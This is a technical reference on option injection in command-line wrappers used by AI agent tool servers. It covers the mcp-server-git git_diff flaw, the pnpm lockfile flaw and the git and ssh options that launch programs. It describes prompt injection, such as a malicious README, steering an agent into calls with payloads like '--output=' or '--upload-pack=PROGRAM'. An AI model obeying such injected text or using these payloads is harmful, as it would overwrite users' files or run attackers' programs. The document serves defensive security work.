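# Option injection in command-line tools run by AI agents

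## What is option injection, and how does it differ from shell injection?

Option injection is a security flaw in software that runs command-line tools. The software passes a tool a value meant as data, such as a search term, file name or branch name, but the value begins with a dash, so the tool treats it as an option, which changes what the tool does. Most options are harmless, but some make the tool overwrite a file or start another program, so a person who controls the value may be able to do much more than the software was meant to allow. The attack does not need a shell, the program that interprets typed commands, so the usual precautions against shell injection do not prevent it.

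The flaw is much older than AI agents. It matters for agents because they do much of their work through long-established tools such as git, find and tar, and a language model supplies the values passed to those tools.

### From the model's call to the tool

An AI agent is a language model together with software that carries out the actions the model picks. The model only produces text, so to search a folder it writes a request that names a function and gives a value for each parameter, and another program does the searching. Often that program is a tool server, which offers an agent a set of callable functions, commonly through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting models to outside software. Under Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), a server publishes a name, a description and a schema of expected parameters for each function, and the model can then find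 and call the functions by itself. MCP calls these functions "tools", but below, "tool" means the command-line program that the server runs, such as grep or git.

A call is short. The example in the July 2026 release announcement from Model Context Protocol (2026) names a function, `search`, and passes it one argument, the text `otters`. The server's author could write the search code from scratch, but it is far less work to write a wrapper, a few lines that turn the call into a command line for a tool that already exists. Here is one in Python, for a function that searches a file of notes with grep, which prints the lines of a file that match a pattern:

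```python
def search_notes(pattern):
    return subprocess.run(
        ["grep", "-n", pattern, "notes.txt"],
        capture_output=True, text=True)
```

The `-n` makes grep print line numbers. The model supplies `pattern`, and the author fixed everything else in advance.

The schema does not necessarily protect this wrapper. The security considerations in Model Context Protocol require servers to validate all tool inputs, but how much is checked depends on what the schema's author specified. The weather function in the specification's examples declares its location parameter as a string without restricting its value, so `--help` would be valid. The specification also recommends that clients show the inputs to the user before a call, but here the user would see a pattern and a value, not the command line that the wrapper builds from them.

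### What arrives at the tool

On Linux, one program starts another with the execve system call and passes it an argument vector, or argv. Ubuntu's manual page describes argv as an array of pointers to strings. By convention, the first string holds the program's file name, and a null pointer marks the end of the array. Because the strings arrive separately, a space inside a value does no harm, but nothing in the array marks one string as an option and the next as a file name. The new program has to work that out from the text, mostly from the first character.

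The Open Group's *Utility Conventions* (2013), part of POSIX, the common standard for Unix-like systems, defines an option as a hyphen followed by a single letter or digit, an option-argument as the value that belongs to certain options, and operands as the arguments after all of these. In `grep -C 3 otters notes.txt`, the option `-C` prints lines of context around each match, `3` is its option-argument, and `otters` and `notes.txt` are the operands. Under one of the guidelines, programs should treat an argument as an option whenever they can identify it as one. A tool that reads a stray value as an option is therefore doing what the standard recommends.

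Many programs parse their arguments with a library function, getopt. According to Linux man-pages' *getopt(3)*, any element of argv that starts with a dash is an option element, unless it is exactly `-` or `--`. The `--` marks the end of options, and a program should treat everything after it as operands. The rule applies wherever the string came from, so getopt treats a dash that the wrapper's author typed the same as one that came from a web page through a language model.

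An option and its value can also fit into a single string. In grep, `-C3` means the same as `-C` followed by `3`. GNU, the project behind many of the standard tools on Linux, added long options, which begin with two dashes and a name, as in `--context=3`. This matters for option injection because the attacker usually controls only one parameter, and so one string, which is enough to choose an option and specify what it should act on. Users can shorten a long option as long as the abbreviation is unique, according to GNU C Library's *Argument Syntax*, so `--hel` works as `--help`. Some programs also accept long options with only one dash, using the function described in Linux man-pages' *getopt_long_only(3)*.

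When an option requires an argument, getopt takes the next string as that argument, even if it starts with a dash. In the manual's example, a program's `-n` option requires a value, so `prog -n -1` makes `-1` the value of `-n`, not a separate option. Similarly, grep treats the string straight after `-e` as a pattern, with or without a leading dash. This does not apply to options whose argument is optional. POSIX has the program look for an optional argument only within the same string as the option, so it parses the next string separately and can read a leading dash as the start of another option.

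### Options after operands

The Open Group's guidelines put all options before the operands. If every tool followed that rule, a value could be misread as an option only if no operand came before it. In `grep otters FILE`, where the search word is fixed and the model supplies the file name, `otters` would end the options, so the file name would be safe.

By default, GNU's getopt recognizes options even after operands, reordering argv as it scans so that the operands end up last. Debian's *getopt.texi*, the source text of the GNU manual, adds that this works even with programs whose authors never expected it. This is convenient for someone who remembers an option late, but Michael Kerrisk considered it a security risk in *getopt() argument permuting considered risky* (2004), a message to the mailing list for glibc, the GNU C library. Kerrisk's main example was a script that passes grep a fixed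 search string and then a file name from a user. Kerrisk argued that an experienced author would rightly consider that line safe on other Unix systems, but that it was not safe on a glibc system. The message also described a failure with no attacker, in which a program that takes a negative number as its last argument is moved to Linux and reads the number as an option.

A user can turn the reordering off by setting the environment variable `POSIXLY_CORRECT`, and a programmer can do it by putting a plus sign at the start of the option list passed to getopt. A wrapper's author should not count on either. The operating system doesn't determine whether arguments are reordered, so two tools on the same machine can differ. According to a comment in Cygwin's code, quoted in a reply in Sourceware's *BUG: getopt does not permute argv correctly*, the BSD version of getopt has never reordered arguments.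 The reply adds that getopt_long, the related function for long options, does so by default.

Tools can also differ in how they treat `--help`. According to GNU's *Common options*, a manual chapter that covers a group of programs, many of those programs take arbitrary strings as arguments and treat `--help` as an option only when it is the sole argument. Otherwise, they treat it as ordinary text. There is no general rule for how a particular tool reads a particular string, so the place for a wrapper's author to look is the tool's own manual.

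### A search for `--help`

Suppose a user asks an agent where the project notes mention the `--help` option. This is a reasonable question and nobody is attacking anything. The model calls the function with the pattern `--help`, and the wrapper starts grep with this argument vector:

```
argv[0]  grep
argv[1]  -n
argv[2]  --help
argv[3]  notes.txt
```

The author meant `argv[2]` as an operand, but grep parses it as the option `--help`, prints a usage message and exits without searching `notes.txt`. Under GNU's convention for its programs, `--help` writes to standard output, makes the program ignore the other arguments and exits successfully. The successful exit makes the mistake hard to notice. In Linux man-pages' *grep(1)*, an exit status of 0 normally means that grep selected a line, and 1 means that it selected none. A wrapper that relies on the exit status will treat the search as successful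 and return the usage message to the model as lines from the notes.

The pattern `-C3` fails differently. grep parses it as an option for three lines of context, which leaves `notes.txt` as the first operand, and grep uses the first operand as the pattern. With no file left to search, grep searches standard input for the text "notes.txt".

Would a shell have made any difference? The wrapper could have built one line of text and given it to a shell, with or without quotation marks around the pattern:

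```
No shell, a list:      ["grep", "-n", "--help", "notes.txt"]
Shell, no quotes:      grep -n --help notes.txt
Shell, with quotes:    grep -n '--help' notes.txt
```

All three produce the argument vector shown above. A shell splits a line into words at spaces and tabs, as InformIT's *Arguments, Options, and the Environment* explains, and quotation marks keep a piece of text together as one word. The shell then removes the quotation marks, so grep never receives them. "All grep receives is a list of arguments," said a reply in a GNU bug thread to a teacher who wanted grep's manual to explain quoting. The manual's *Usage* section warns that a command with a correctly quoted pattern variable can still behave unexpectedly if the pattern begins with a dash. Python's quoting function, `shlex.quote`, returns `--help` unchanged because it contains no characters that are special to a shell.

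Avoiding the shell is good advice for other reasons, but it can make a wrapper seem safe from option injection when it isn't. In a comment on Python's bug tracker, aldwinaldwin (2019) quotes the documentation of the module that the wrapper uses, which says that because the module does not call a shell by itself, all characters "can safely be passed to child processes". This is true of shell injection, but the child process may still treat a value that starts with a dash as an option. OpenStack's *Use subprocess securely* fixes shell injection in a ping function by passing a list that ends in the user's value, but the value is still in a position where ping looks for options. The documentation for Pyre, a code analyser for Python, recommends the same fix but notes that arguments to an executable can still be dangerous.

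### The contrast with shell injection

In shell injection the value contains characters that a shell interprets as commands. Take the version of the wrapper that uses a shell and no quotes, and give it the pattern `otters notes.txt; echo hello`. The shell receives this line:

```
grep -n otters notes.txt; echo hello notes.txt
```

The semicolon ends one command and begins another, so the shell runs the search and then prints "hello notes.txt". Any other command could replace `echo`. If the list version is given the same pattern, grep searches for lines containing the entire pattern, including the semicolon, and presumably finds none.

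| | Shell injection | Option injection |
|---|---|---|
| What the value contains | Characters special to a shell, such as `;` | Usually a leading dash |
| Which program misreads it | The shell, before the tool starts | The tool, after it has started |
| Needs a shell | Yes | No |
| Correct quoting | Stops it | Changes nothing |
| A list of arguments and no shell | Stops it | Changes nothing |
| What an attacker gains | Any command the shell can run | Whatever the tool's options allow |

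For many tools, option injection is less serious than shell injection, as the last row suggests. An attacker who can only add `--help` to a grep command gains nothing. But when a tool has an option that starts other programs, option injection is almost as serious as shell injection.

One program can have both flaws. An April 2026 advisory, reproduced on GCVE's *CWE-88* page, describes both in mcp-ssh, a tool server that opens connections to other machines with ssh. The server passed a host name from the model to ssh without separating it from the options. On Windows it also started ssh through the command shell, which parsed every argument a second time. Version 1.3.5 fixed the shell injection by no longer using the shell. That change alone would not have fixed the option injection, so the maintainers also added the end-of-options marker and a check that refuses host names with a leading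 dash.

### Option injection and argument injection

Published advisories usually file option injection under CWE-88, "argument injection", in MITRE's public catalogue of software weaknesses, CWE. *CWE-88* describes a product that builds a command string for another component but "does not properly delimit the intended arguments, options, or switches within that command string". The entry is a child of CWE-77, command injection, while shell injection has a separate entry, CWE-78.

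Argument injection is the wider term because it also covers values that do damage by becoming several arguments, even if they don't start with a dash. If software pastes a value into a command string, a space or quotation mark in the value can end one argument and begin the next. MITRE gives a real example, PHPMailer, a library for sending e-mail. PHPMailer checked that the sender's address was well formed, but a well-formed address may contain spaces, and an attacker could use them to add further options for the mail program. The added arguments can also be something other than options, such as a second file name. In this reference, option injection means that a value meant as data is read as an option. In the cases that matter most for agents, the value stays a single string throughout.

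The first remedy in MITRE's entry is to pass the arguments as an array instead of one string, and MITRE rates its effectiveness as high. This works well against values that split in two, but it does nothing against a leading dash, as the grep wrapper shows. A developer who reads no further will write a wrapper that is still vulnerable to option injection.

MITRE's other worked example is closer to the agent case. A small Perl program lists a file with `ls -l` after checking that the name contains only letters, digits, underscores and hyphens. The check blocks every character that a shell could misuse, but it allows `-aR`, which makes the program list the whole directory, including hidden files and everything in its subdirectories. MITRE suggests three fixes: listing the file in the program's own code, putting the end-of-options marker before the name, or rejecting names that start with a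 hyphen.

### Why a value from the model needs the same suspicion

In the Perl program, the file name plainly comes from outside. With an agent, the value comes from a model working for the user, on the user's own machine, but prompt injection makes it unsafe to trust. Prompt injection is text that an agent reads as data but that steers the model as if it were an instruction. The mcp-ssh advisory on the GCVE page lists web pages, e-mails, files in a repository and the output of other tool servers as places where such text can sit. It also points out that the attack needs no malicious user, only a model that takes in the attacker's text at some point in the session. The text can lead the model to call an ordinary function with a value the attacker chose. The wrapper receives that value as an ordinary string, so whoever writes the wrapper has to assume that the value may have come from a stranger.

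## How did one tool call make a git server overwrite a file?

In December 2025 the maintainers of mcp-server-git fixed an option injection flaw, now listed publicly as CVE-2025-68144. The server gives an agent functions such as `git_commit`, `git_log` and `git_diff` for working with git, the program that most software projects use to record their changes. Anthropic, which introduced MCP, maintains the server. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic’s official Git MCP server hit by chained flaws* (2026) describes it as the reference implementation for git, meant to show developers how to expose repositories to agents safely. Cyata, the security company that found the flaw, published its account in *How We Found Code Execution in Anthropic’s Official Git MCP Server*.

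### One line of Python

The flawed function has a single line of code in its body. Without its type declarations, it looked like this:

```python
def git_diff(repo, target, context_lines=3):
    return repo.git.diff(f"--unified={context_lines}", target)
```

A diff is a listing of the lines that differ between two versions of some files. The model supplies `target`, which should hold a revision, meaning a name for a recorded state of the project. PyPI's *mcp-server-git*, the package's download page, describes it as the "branch or commit to compare with". The call to `repo.git.diff` goes through GitPython, a library that starts git with the strings it receives. If the model asks for a comparison with the branch `main`, git gets this argument vector:

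```
argv[0]  git
argv[1]  diff
argv[2]  --unified=3
argv[3]  main
```

Now suppose that the model makes this call instead:

```json
{"name": "git_diff",
 "arguments": {"repo_path": "/home/user/repo",
               "target": "--output=/tmp/scratch.txt"}}
```

The schema accepts `--output=/tmp/scratch.txt` as the `target` because `target` can be any string. That string becomes the last element of the argument vector, where git treats it as an option. According to Git's manual, `--output=<file>` sends the diff to a file instead of standard output, so the caller can choose the file through `target` alone.

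The other parameter, `context_lines`, was much safer, although the function doesn't check it either. Its value always reaches git attached to `--unified=`, so git can only read it as that option's argument. Even if the schema had allowed text, a value of `--help` would have reached git as `--unified=--help`, which git would have rejected because the option accepts only numbers.

### Why git empties the file

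One might expect git to leave the file alone when there is no difference to write. It does not, because it opens the file while it is still reading its options. The function in Git's source that handles `--output` contains these two lines:

```c
path = prefix_filename(ctx->prefix, arg);
options->file = xfopen(path, "w");
```

Git works out the file's path, then opens the file for writing. In C, the mode `"w"` creates the file if it doesn't exist and empties it if it does. The old contents are therefore gone before git compares anything, and a later error would not restore them.

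Git then carries on with what is left of the command. The string that should have named a revision has turned into an option, so there is no revision. In that case, according to Git's manual, `git diff` compares the files in the working folder with the index, the staging area for the next commit. If the user has no unstaged changes, the diff is empty and so is the file. This is easy to reproduce with a scratch file, in a repository where every change to a tracked file is already staged or committed:

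```
$ echo "some text" > /tmp/scratch.txt
$ git diff --unified=3 --output=/tmp/scratch.txt
$ wc -c /tmp/scratch.txt
0 /tmp/scratch.txt
```

If there are unstaged changes, git writes them to the file in diff format. Either way the old text is lost.

The result gives the agent no sign of a problem, because git sends its output to the file and the function returns an empty string. In the copy of the server's code on Glama's *git_diff* page, which dates from after the fix, the reply to the model consists of the heading "Diff with" and the target, followed by whatever the function returns. A heading with nothing under it could reasonably be taken to mean that there were no differences. The same copy labels `git_diff` as read-only and non-destructive for MCP clients. Both labels would have been wrong for the old function, and a client that relied on them might have allowed the call without asking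 the user.

### What the flaw allowed

An attacker who controlled `target` could empty or overwrite any file the server process had permission to write. The attacker didn't need access to the machine, because a prompt injection, such as one in the malicious README that Cyata mentions, could lead the model to make the call. The server had to open an existing repository first, but someone who has installed a git server presumably has one.

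Restricting the server to one repository would not have prevented the overwrite, because a check on `repo_path` only limits which repository git opens, and the file name after `--output=` can point anywhere. A container limits the damage to the folders the user shares with it, but the Docker example on the PyPI page shares `/Users/username`, a whole home folder on a Mac, with a note to replace it with the path the server should be able to reach.

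Cyata calls the result arbitrary file deletion and gives the example of `.bashrc`, a settings file that a shell reads when it starts. The official advisory's term, "overwriting", is more accurate because the file remains but its contents are gone. For most purposes, this is as bad as deletion. It can also be worse than losing data, because a program that reads its restrictions from a file may run without them when the file is empty.

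The flaw did not by itself let an attacker run code. `--output` does not start a program. Any text it writes is a diff of the user's changes, so the attacker chooses where the text goes but not what it contains. An attacker who could also edit files in the repository would have some influence over that diff, but the call does not provide that ability.

Cyata demonstrated code execution using `git_init` and a separate means of writing files, such as Anthropic's filesystem server, without using `git_diff`. The coverage can obscure this. *Anthropic MCP Server Flaws Lead to Code Execution, Data Exposure* (Arghire) reports code execution, file reading and file deletion as the combined results of three flaws. Besides the `git_diff` flaw, there were two path flaws: `git_init` would create a repository in any folder (CVE-2025-68143), and the server did not enforce its own `--repository` restriction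 (CVE-2025-68145).

The option injection also affected `git_checkout`, which switches to another branch and passed its branch name to git in the same way, according to MITRE's official record for CVE-2025-68144 (2025). The record's only example value is for `git_diff`.

### The two checks in the repair

The repaired function, as Glama reproduces it, has two new steps before the old line. Here it is without type declarations and with a shorter error message:

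```python
def git_diff(repo, target, context_lines=3):
    if target.startswith("-"):
        raise BadName("target cannot start with '-'")
    repo.rev_parse(target)
    return repo.git.diff(f"--unified={context_lines}", target)
```

The `if` statement refuses any value with a leading dash. `rev_parse` then looks the value up in the repository and raises an error if it doesn't name a real revision. For an ordinary attack either check would do, since a repository is very unlikely to contain a revision called `--output=/tmp/scratch.txt`. They differ in the less ordinary cases:

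| Value of `target` | Leading-dash check | Revision check |
|---|---|---|
| `main`, an existing branch | Accepts | Accepts |
| `--output=/tmp/scratch.txt`, no such revision | Refuses | Refuses |
| `--output=/tmp/scratch.txt`, planted as a revision name | Refuses | Accepts |
| `notes.txt`, a file and not a revision | Accepts | Refuses |

The developers gave the case in the third row as their reason for the dash check. They describe the check in a code comment as defence in depth, in case the repository contains a malicious ref (a stored name for a revision, such as a branch) that begins with a dash, for example because someone has tampered with the repository's files. The lookup would approve such a name because it exists in the repository, but git would then read it as an option because of the leading dash.

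The last row doesn't involve option injection. `git diff` accepts file paths as well as revisions, so without the lookup, git would treat `notes.txt` as a path and show the unstaged changes in that file. The agent would get a plausible diff, but not the one it requested. With the lookup, the call returns an error instead, as it does for a misspelled branch name.

Putting the end-of-options marker, `--`, in front of the value would have broken the function, because `git diff` uses `--` to separate revisions from paths. With `git diff --unified=3 -- main`, git would look for a file called `main` instead of comparing branches.

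The developers have kept both checks and since extended them. According to a later README, copied on Vibe Index's *git* page, `target` can be a range such as `a..b`, which compares two revisions. Each end of the range has to resolve to a revision, and neither may start with a dash. The same rules cover the server's prompt template for summarizing changes, which also accepts a target. When a value in a function call fails a check, the server returns the error as text so the model can read it and correct the call.

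### From June to December 2025

Cyata sent Anthropic two reports of its findings through HackerOne, a service that passes reports from security researchers to companies. Only the second included the option injection.

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 24 June | Cyata reports that the server does not check `repo_path` and that `git_init` can expose files |
| 25 June | The report receives the status "informative" |
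| 6 July | Cyata sends a second report, with the option injection in `git_diff` and the code execution |
| 24 July | Anthropic reopens the report |
| 10 September | Anthropic accepts it |
| 17 December | The developers commit the fix, and the three flaws receive CVE numbers |
| 18 December | Version 2025.12.18 comes out |

Anthropic marked the first report "Informative", which is roughly HackerOne's term for a report that contains something useful but does not call for a fix. Anthropic did not yet know about the option injection, so this response was not a judgment of it. Because the first report had failed, Cyata's researchers looked for something with more direct impact, which led them to `git_diff`.

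The option injection still took 164 days to fix, from 6 July to 17 December, and 98 of those came after Anthropic had accepted the report. That is a long time for a repair that added a few lines to a function. Two new versions came out in the meantime, on 25 September and 25 November, according to piwheels' *mcp-server-git* page, which lists builds of the package. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-1622* (2026), an entry in a database of flaws in open-source packages, marks both as vulnerable, along with all eleven earlier releases back to November 2024. Cyata's timeline gives no reason for the delay. MITRE's record made the flaw public on 17 December, and Cyata published its account on 20 January 2026.

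### Two version numbers and two scores

Sources differ on which version contains the fix. MITRE's record lists 2025.12.17, with advice to update "when it is released", and NIST's *CVE-2025-68144 Detail* (2025), the entry in the US government's vulnerability database, repeats this. But the release history on piwheels goes straight from 2025.11.25 to 2025.12.18. The server's recent version numbers are release dates, and MITRE's record came out late on 17 December, apparently in the expectation of a release that day. The release came on the 18th. GitHub's *GHSA-9XWC-HFWC-8W59* (2025), the advisory on which the other entries draw, has listed 2025.12.18 since a revision on 20 December.

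So the version to install is 2025.12.18 or later. The discrepancy doesn't affect scanners that compare version numbers, since every vulnerable release is older than both dates. It matters only to someone who tries to install 2025.12.17, which doesn't exist.

The severity scores differ because they use different versions of CVSS, the common scoring system for vulnerabilities, which runs from 0 to 10. GitHub's advisory uses version 4.0 and gives a score of 6.3, or medium. GitLab's *CVE-2025-68144* (2025) uses the older version 3.1 and gives 7.1, or high. Both describe nearly the same flaw. An attacker can reach it over a network without an account, a user has to be involved in some way, and the attack seriously damages the integrity of data without revealing any of it.

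GitHub's and GitLab's assessments differ in where they count the damage. CVSS 4.0 rates harm to the vulnerable system separately from harm to other systems that depend on it or are affected through it. GitHub's assessment puts all of the harm in the second group, presumably because the overwritten files belong to the user's machine and not to the git server. GitLab's assessment doesn't separate the two and counts the loss of integrity directly. This choice can change a score considerably. VulnCheck's *git-mcp-server 2.15.1 Argument Injection via Git Ref Parameters* gives a CVSS 4.0 score of 8.7 to a later `--output` flaw in a different git server, placing the harm on the vulnerable system and assuming no user involvement. The two flaws would be far apart in a list sorted by score, although both let an attacker make git write to a file of the attacker's choice.

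These scores don't measure whether anyone has used the flaw. MITRE's record includes a separate assessment by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, dated 18 December 2025, a month before Cyata published its account. CISA listed no exploitation but judged that an attack could be automated.

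## How do git, ssh and rsync options start other programs?

The `--output` option let an attacker overwrite a file, but some other git options take the name of a program, which git then starts. ssh and rsync have such options too. All three tools exchange data with a second program, usually on another machine, so they have to start that program or find a way to reach it. They have defaults for this, and the options are for users whose set-up is different, such as someone who keeps git in an unusual folder on the server.

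The damage an injected option can do by starting a helper program depends mainly on which machine the program runs on and what else has to happen before it starts.

### A fetch, step by step

`git fetch` downloads new commits from another copy of a repository. Suppose a tool server offers a function for this and the model supplies the branch name `main`. The wrapper runs `git fetch origin main`, and git takes these steps:

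1. It looks up `origin` in the repository's configuration and finds an address, for example `ssh://git@example.org/srv/notes.git`.
2. It chooses a transport, the method of reaching the other copy, from the form of the address. Here the transport is ssh.
3. It builds a command for the server from a program name, `git-upload-pack`, and the path of the repository.
4. It starts ssh on the local machine. ssh logs in to the server, where a shell runs the command.
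5. On the server, `git-upload-pack` finds out which objects (git's units of stored data) the client is missing, packs them and sends them back.

The program has "upload" in its name because, from the server's side, a fetch is an upload. In the source code of Git 2.53, step 4 normally produces this argument vector:

```
argv[0]  ssh
argv[1]  -o
argv[2]  SendEnv=GIT_PROTOCOL
argv[3]  git@example.org
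argv[4]  git-upload-pack '/srv/notes.git'
```

The local ssh receives the last string as a single argument. The shell on the server then splits it into a program name and a path.

### How `--upload-pack` substitutes another program

If the command line includes `--upload-pack`, git uses its value in step 3 instead of the default name. According to git's manual, a user might need this because the ssh server ignores the set-up scripts for login shells, so it may not find a privately installed copy of git. The user can then give the full path with `--upload-pack`.

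git doesn't check that the value names a git program. It writes the value, a space and the quoted path into one line:

```
Default:                      git-upload-pack '/srv/notes.git'
With --upload-pack=PROGRAM:   PROGRAM '/srv/notes.git'
```

The quotation marks protect only the path. Hamano added them in an early git patch, *Use sq_quote() to properly quote the parameter to call shell*, and deliberately left the program unquoted because "the user should know what he is doing." In the patch's example, a value of `echo foo` supplies the first two words of the command, so a user can add arguments as well as a program name. That was reasonable when the person typing the option also chose its value, but in an option injection the user may never see the value.

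A shell interprets the whole line, so the value can contain any shell syntax. Even if a wrapper passes arguments as a list to avoid using a shell, git can still start one. If the substituted program doesn't understand git's protocol, the fetch fails, but only after the program has started.

The wrapper's other arguments don't stop the injected option from working. If `--upload-pack=PROGRAM` is passed as the branch name, git still connects to `origin` and fetches the branches configured for that remote. If it replaces `origin`, git uses the current branch's remote, or `origin` if none is configured, according to Git's manual.

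### Which transports use the value

The address of the repository determines whether the program runs, and where:

| Address | What git does with the value | Where the program runs |
|---|---|---|
| A local path or `file://` | Puts it in a command for a local shell | The user's machine |
| `ssh://` or `host:path` | Sends it through ssh as part of a command | The server |
| `git://` | Sends it to the git daemon as part of a request | Nowhere, unless the daemon recognizes the request |
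| `https://` | Ignores it | Nowhere |

With a local address, the program named by `--upload-pack` runs with all the permissions of the process that started git. With ssh, it runs under the account that logged in to the server, which may have far fewer permissions. Large hosting services such as GitHub accept only git's own commands over ssh. An injected `--upload-pack` would therefore do little to a developer whose only remote is on GitHub, whether the address uses HTTPS or ssh.

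That protection disappears if the function also lets the model choose the remote, because an attacker who controls both values can pick a local address.

For HTTPS, git instead hands the connection to a remote helper, a separate local program that makes web requests. An old copy of Git's documentation for remote helpers describes a `servpath` setting that lets git pass the value of `--upload-pack` to a helper, but the HTTPS helper doesn't use that setting.

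An address can also select a remote helper explicitly, in the form `<transport>::<address>`. The `ext` helper runs a command contained in the address. Because this could start a program without any option, git refuses `ext` addresses unless the user has allowed them.

### The pnpm flaw, CVE-2026-50014

pnpm, a package manager for JavaScript, had an option injection flaw of this kind until 2026. A project that uses pnpm has a lockfile, `pnpm-lock.yaml`, which records the exact version of every package the project depends on. When a package comes from a git repository, the lockfile records a commit by its hash, a string of 40 hexadecimal characters.

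Corgea's *pnpm*, a copy of the project's advisory, shows the two calls that used the hash:

```js
await execGit(['fetch', '--depth', '1', 'origin', resolution.commit],
              { cwd: tempLocation })
await execGit(['checkout', resolution.commit], { cwd: tempLocation })
```

pnpm treated `resolution.commit` as an ordinary string and never checked that it was a hash. If someone replaced the hash in the lockfile with an `--upload-pack` option, the first call produced this argument vector:

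```
argv[0]  git
argv[1]  fetch
argv[2]  --depth
argv[3]  1
argv[4]  origin
argv[5]  --upload-pack=PROGRAM
```

git accepts options after operands here, so `origin` in front of the value made no difference. The second call wasn't needed for the attack. `git checkout` has no `--upload-pack` option and would have rejected the value, but only after the fetch had run the program.

To exploit the flaw, an attacker had to change the lockfile, for example through a pull request that nobody read closely, and someone then had to run `pnpm install`. The first call ran only for hosts on pnpm's list for shallow fetching, which downloads just the commit needed instead of the full history. By default, that list consists of large hosting services. The transport also had to use `--upload-pack`.

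AutoFyn, which discovered the flaw, tested it with a local repository and a command that created an empty file, and the file appeared. The repository's address had the form `file://githost/...`. git ignores the host name in such an address, so AutoFyn presumably included it to match pnpm's list.

MITRE's *CVE 2026 50014* (2026) states, as the advisory does, that HTTPS ignores the option, while SSH and local transports can execute the command. This is correct, but it leaves out where the command runs. The advisory says the impact is code execution under the account of the user running `pnpm install`, which fits the local transport that AutoFyn tested. Over SSH, the command would run on the server instead.

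The advisory also calls HTTPS immune, which is true as long as the dependency keeps its HTTPS address. But the lockfile stores the repository's address along with the hash, so an attacker who could edit the hash could presumably also change the address to use a local transport.

GitLab's *CVE-2026-50014* (2026) rates the flaw's severity as medium (6.4) and the attack's complexity as high. It lists all versions before 10.34.0 as affected, along with versions from 11.0.0 until 11.4.0. Versions 10.34.0 and 11.4.0 contain the fix.

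Kochan, pnpm's lead maintainer, writes in *pnpm 11.4* that pnpm now checks the commit field before starting git and rejects anything other than a 40-character hexadecimal hash. The advisory had suggested this check together with an end-of-options marker (`--`). The check is enough for both `git fetch` and `git checkout`, since a hexadecimal string can't begin with a dash. The marker would have worked for `git fetch`, but `git checkout -- VALUE` treats the value as a file path, much as `git diff` does.

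The value came straight from a file, so this flaw didn't involve a language model. But coding agents routinely install a project's packages, and an agent that ran a vulnerable pnpm on an unfamiliar project would have been exposed in the same way as a person.

### `--exec` in `git archive` and `git push`

`git archive` packs the files of one revision into an archive, such as a tar file. With `--remote`, it gets the archive from another repository by starting `git-upload-archive` there. *Teach --exec to git-archive --remote* (Hamano, 2006) added the `--exec` option to replace that program, for people whose private copy of git was not on the server's search path. The patch passes the value of `--exec` to the function that opens the connection, in place of the name `git-upload-archive`.

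Ballabio's *git-archive* documents that `--exec` needs `--remote`. Without `--remote`, git reports an error and starts no other program. A wrapper that archives only the local repository is therefore safe from a single injected `--exec`, but an attacker who controls two values could supply both options.

`git push` runs `git-receive-pack` on the receiving end. Either `--receive-pack` or `--exec` alone can replace it with another program. As in a fetch, the program starts when git connects, and it runs on the local machine for a local repository and on the server for ssh. `git fetch-pack`, the lower-level command behind some fetches, also accepts `--exec` as a synonym for `--upload-pack`.

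The `--exec` option has a different meaning in `git rebase`, which reapplies a series of commits on top of another commit. There, it takes a shell command and runs it locally after each reapplied commit, so it needs no connection.

### `-c` and `--config`

`git -c name=value` changes one configuration setting for the duration of one command. It starts nothing by itself, but several settings name a program, and git runs that program if the command has a use for it:

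- `core.sshCommand` replaces ssh when git connects over ssh.
- `remote.<name>.uploadpack` does the same job as `--upload-pack` for one remote.
- `diff.external` names a program that `git diff` runs for files that have changed.
- `core.pager` names the program that displays long output on a terminal.

Unlike the program given to `--upload-pack`, the one set in `core.sshCommand` always runs on the local machine. Git may run it twice, according to git's source code. If git doesn't recognize the program's name as a version of ssh, and no setting specifies the type, git first starts it with `-G` to find out whether it accepts OpenSSH's options. The environment variable `GIT_SSH_COMMAND`, if set, overrides `core.sshCommand`.

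An attacker can rarely inject `-c` as a configuration option, because git treats it as one only before the name of the subcommand, and most wrappers fix the subcommand and put the model's value after it. There, `-c` has whatever meaning the subcommand gives it. For example, `-c` changes a setting in `git -c color.ui=never diff main` but selects a format for showing merges in `git diff -c main`.

`git clone` is an exception. Its `-c` option, or `--config` in long form, writes a setting into the new repository. git applies the setting before it downloads anything, so the setting can affect that same clone, and it stays in the repository for later commands. Whether an injected `--config` works depends on which argument it replaces. If it replaces the address in `git clone VALUE`, git has no repository to clone and stops, but if it replaces the new folder's name in `git clone ADDRESS VALUE`,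 the clone goes ahead.

### Pagers and external diff programs

A pager displays long text one screen at a time. `git --paginate` sends output to the user's pager, but only if standard output is a terminal. Most wrappers capture the output, as the `search_notes` function did, so the pager never starts. The option also has to come before the subcommand. It doesn't specify which program to run, so an attacker would also have to change a setting or an environment variable.

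`git grep` searches the files in a repository, and its `--open-files-in-pager` option, or `-O` for short, is more dangerous. It opens the matching files in a pager, or in a different program if the user attaches that program's name to the option. git starts the program on the local machine, through a shell if necessary, without checking for a terminal. At least one file has to match, but an attacker can often meet that condition because git takes the operand after the injected option as the pattern, as grep did with `notes.txt` after `-C3`.

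The option `--ext-diff` allows `git log` and `git show` to use an external diff program, which replaces git's own listing of changes, for example with a side-by-side view. Git takes the program's name from its configuration or an environment variable, so injecting the option runs a program only if someone has already set one up. `git diff` allows external diff programs by default, so the option adds nothing there.

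`git difftool` uses another program to display changes, and its `--extcmd` option specifies the program to run. Git starts the program only if there is a difference to display, and it normally asks for confirmation first. A wrapper might well turn off this prompt with `--no-prompt`, since no one is there to answer it.

### ssh: `ProxyCommand`

ssh normally opens the network connection to the server by itself. On some networks it can't, because the only way to the server is through another machine. `ProxyCommand` is for such cases. Its value is a command, which ssh runs through the user's shell on the local machine. ssh then exchanges all its data with that command, which should pass it on to the server.

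ssh runs the command before there is any connection to the server. This makes `ProxyCommand` especially useful to an attacker, who needs no account on the server and no valid key. The server doesn't even have to exist. If the command does something unrelated and exits, ssh reports a failed connection, which an agent could easily take for a network problem.

`ProxyCommand` is a configuration setting, and ssh accepts such settings on the command line after `-o`. The setting can be part of the same string as `-o`, so one injected value is enough. A port number shows this harmlessly, since `-G` makes ssh print its configuration without connecting:

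```
$ ssh -G -oPort=2222 example.org | grep '^port '
port 2222
```

As with `git clone`, the result depends on what the value replaces. If it replaces the host name and nothing follows, ssh has no host and prints a usage message. If a remote command follows, as it did in the mcp-ssh case, ssh uses the first word of that command as the host.

A fixed host name doesn't help much, because ssh keeps looking for options after it until it reaches the remote command. For example, a wrapper might run `ssh build.example.org VALUE` so that an agent can run commands on a build server. The wrapper's author has accepted that the model can run anything on that server, but if the value begins with a dash, ssh may read it as an option and run a program on the user's own machine.

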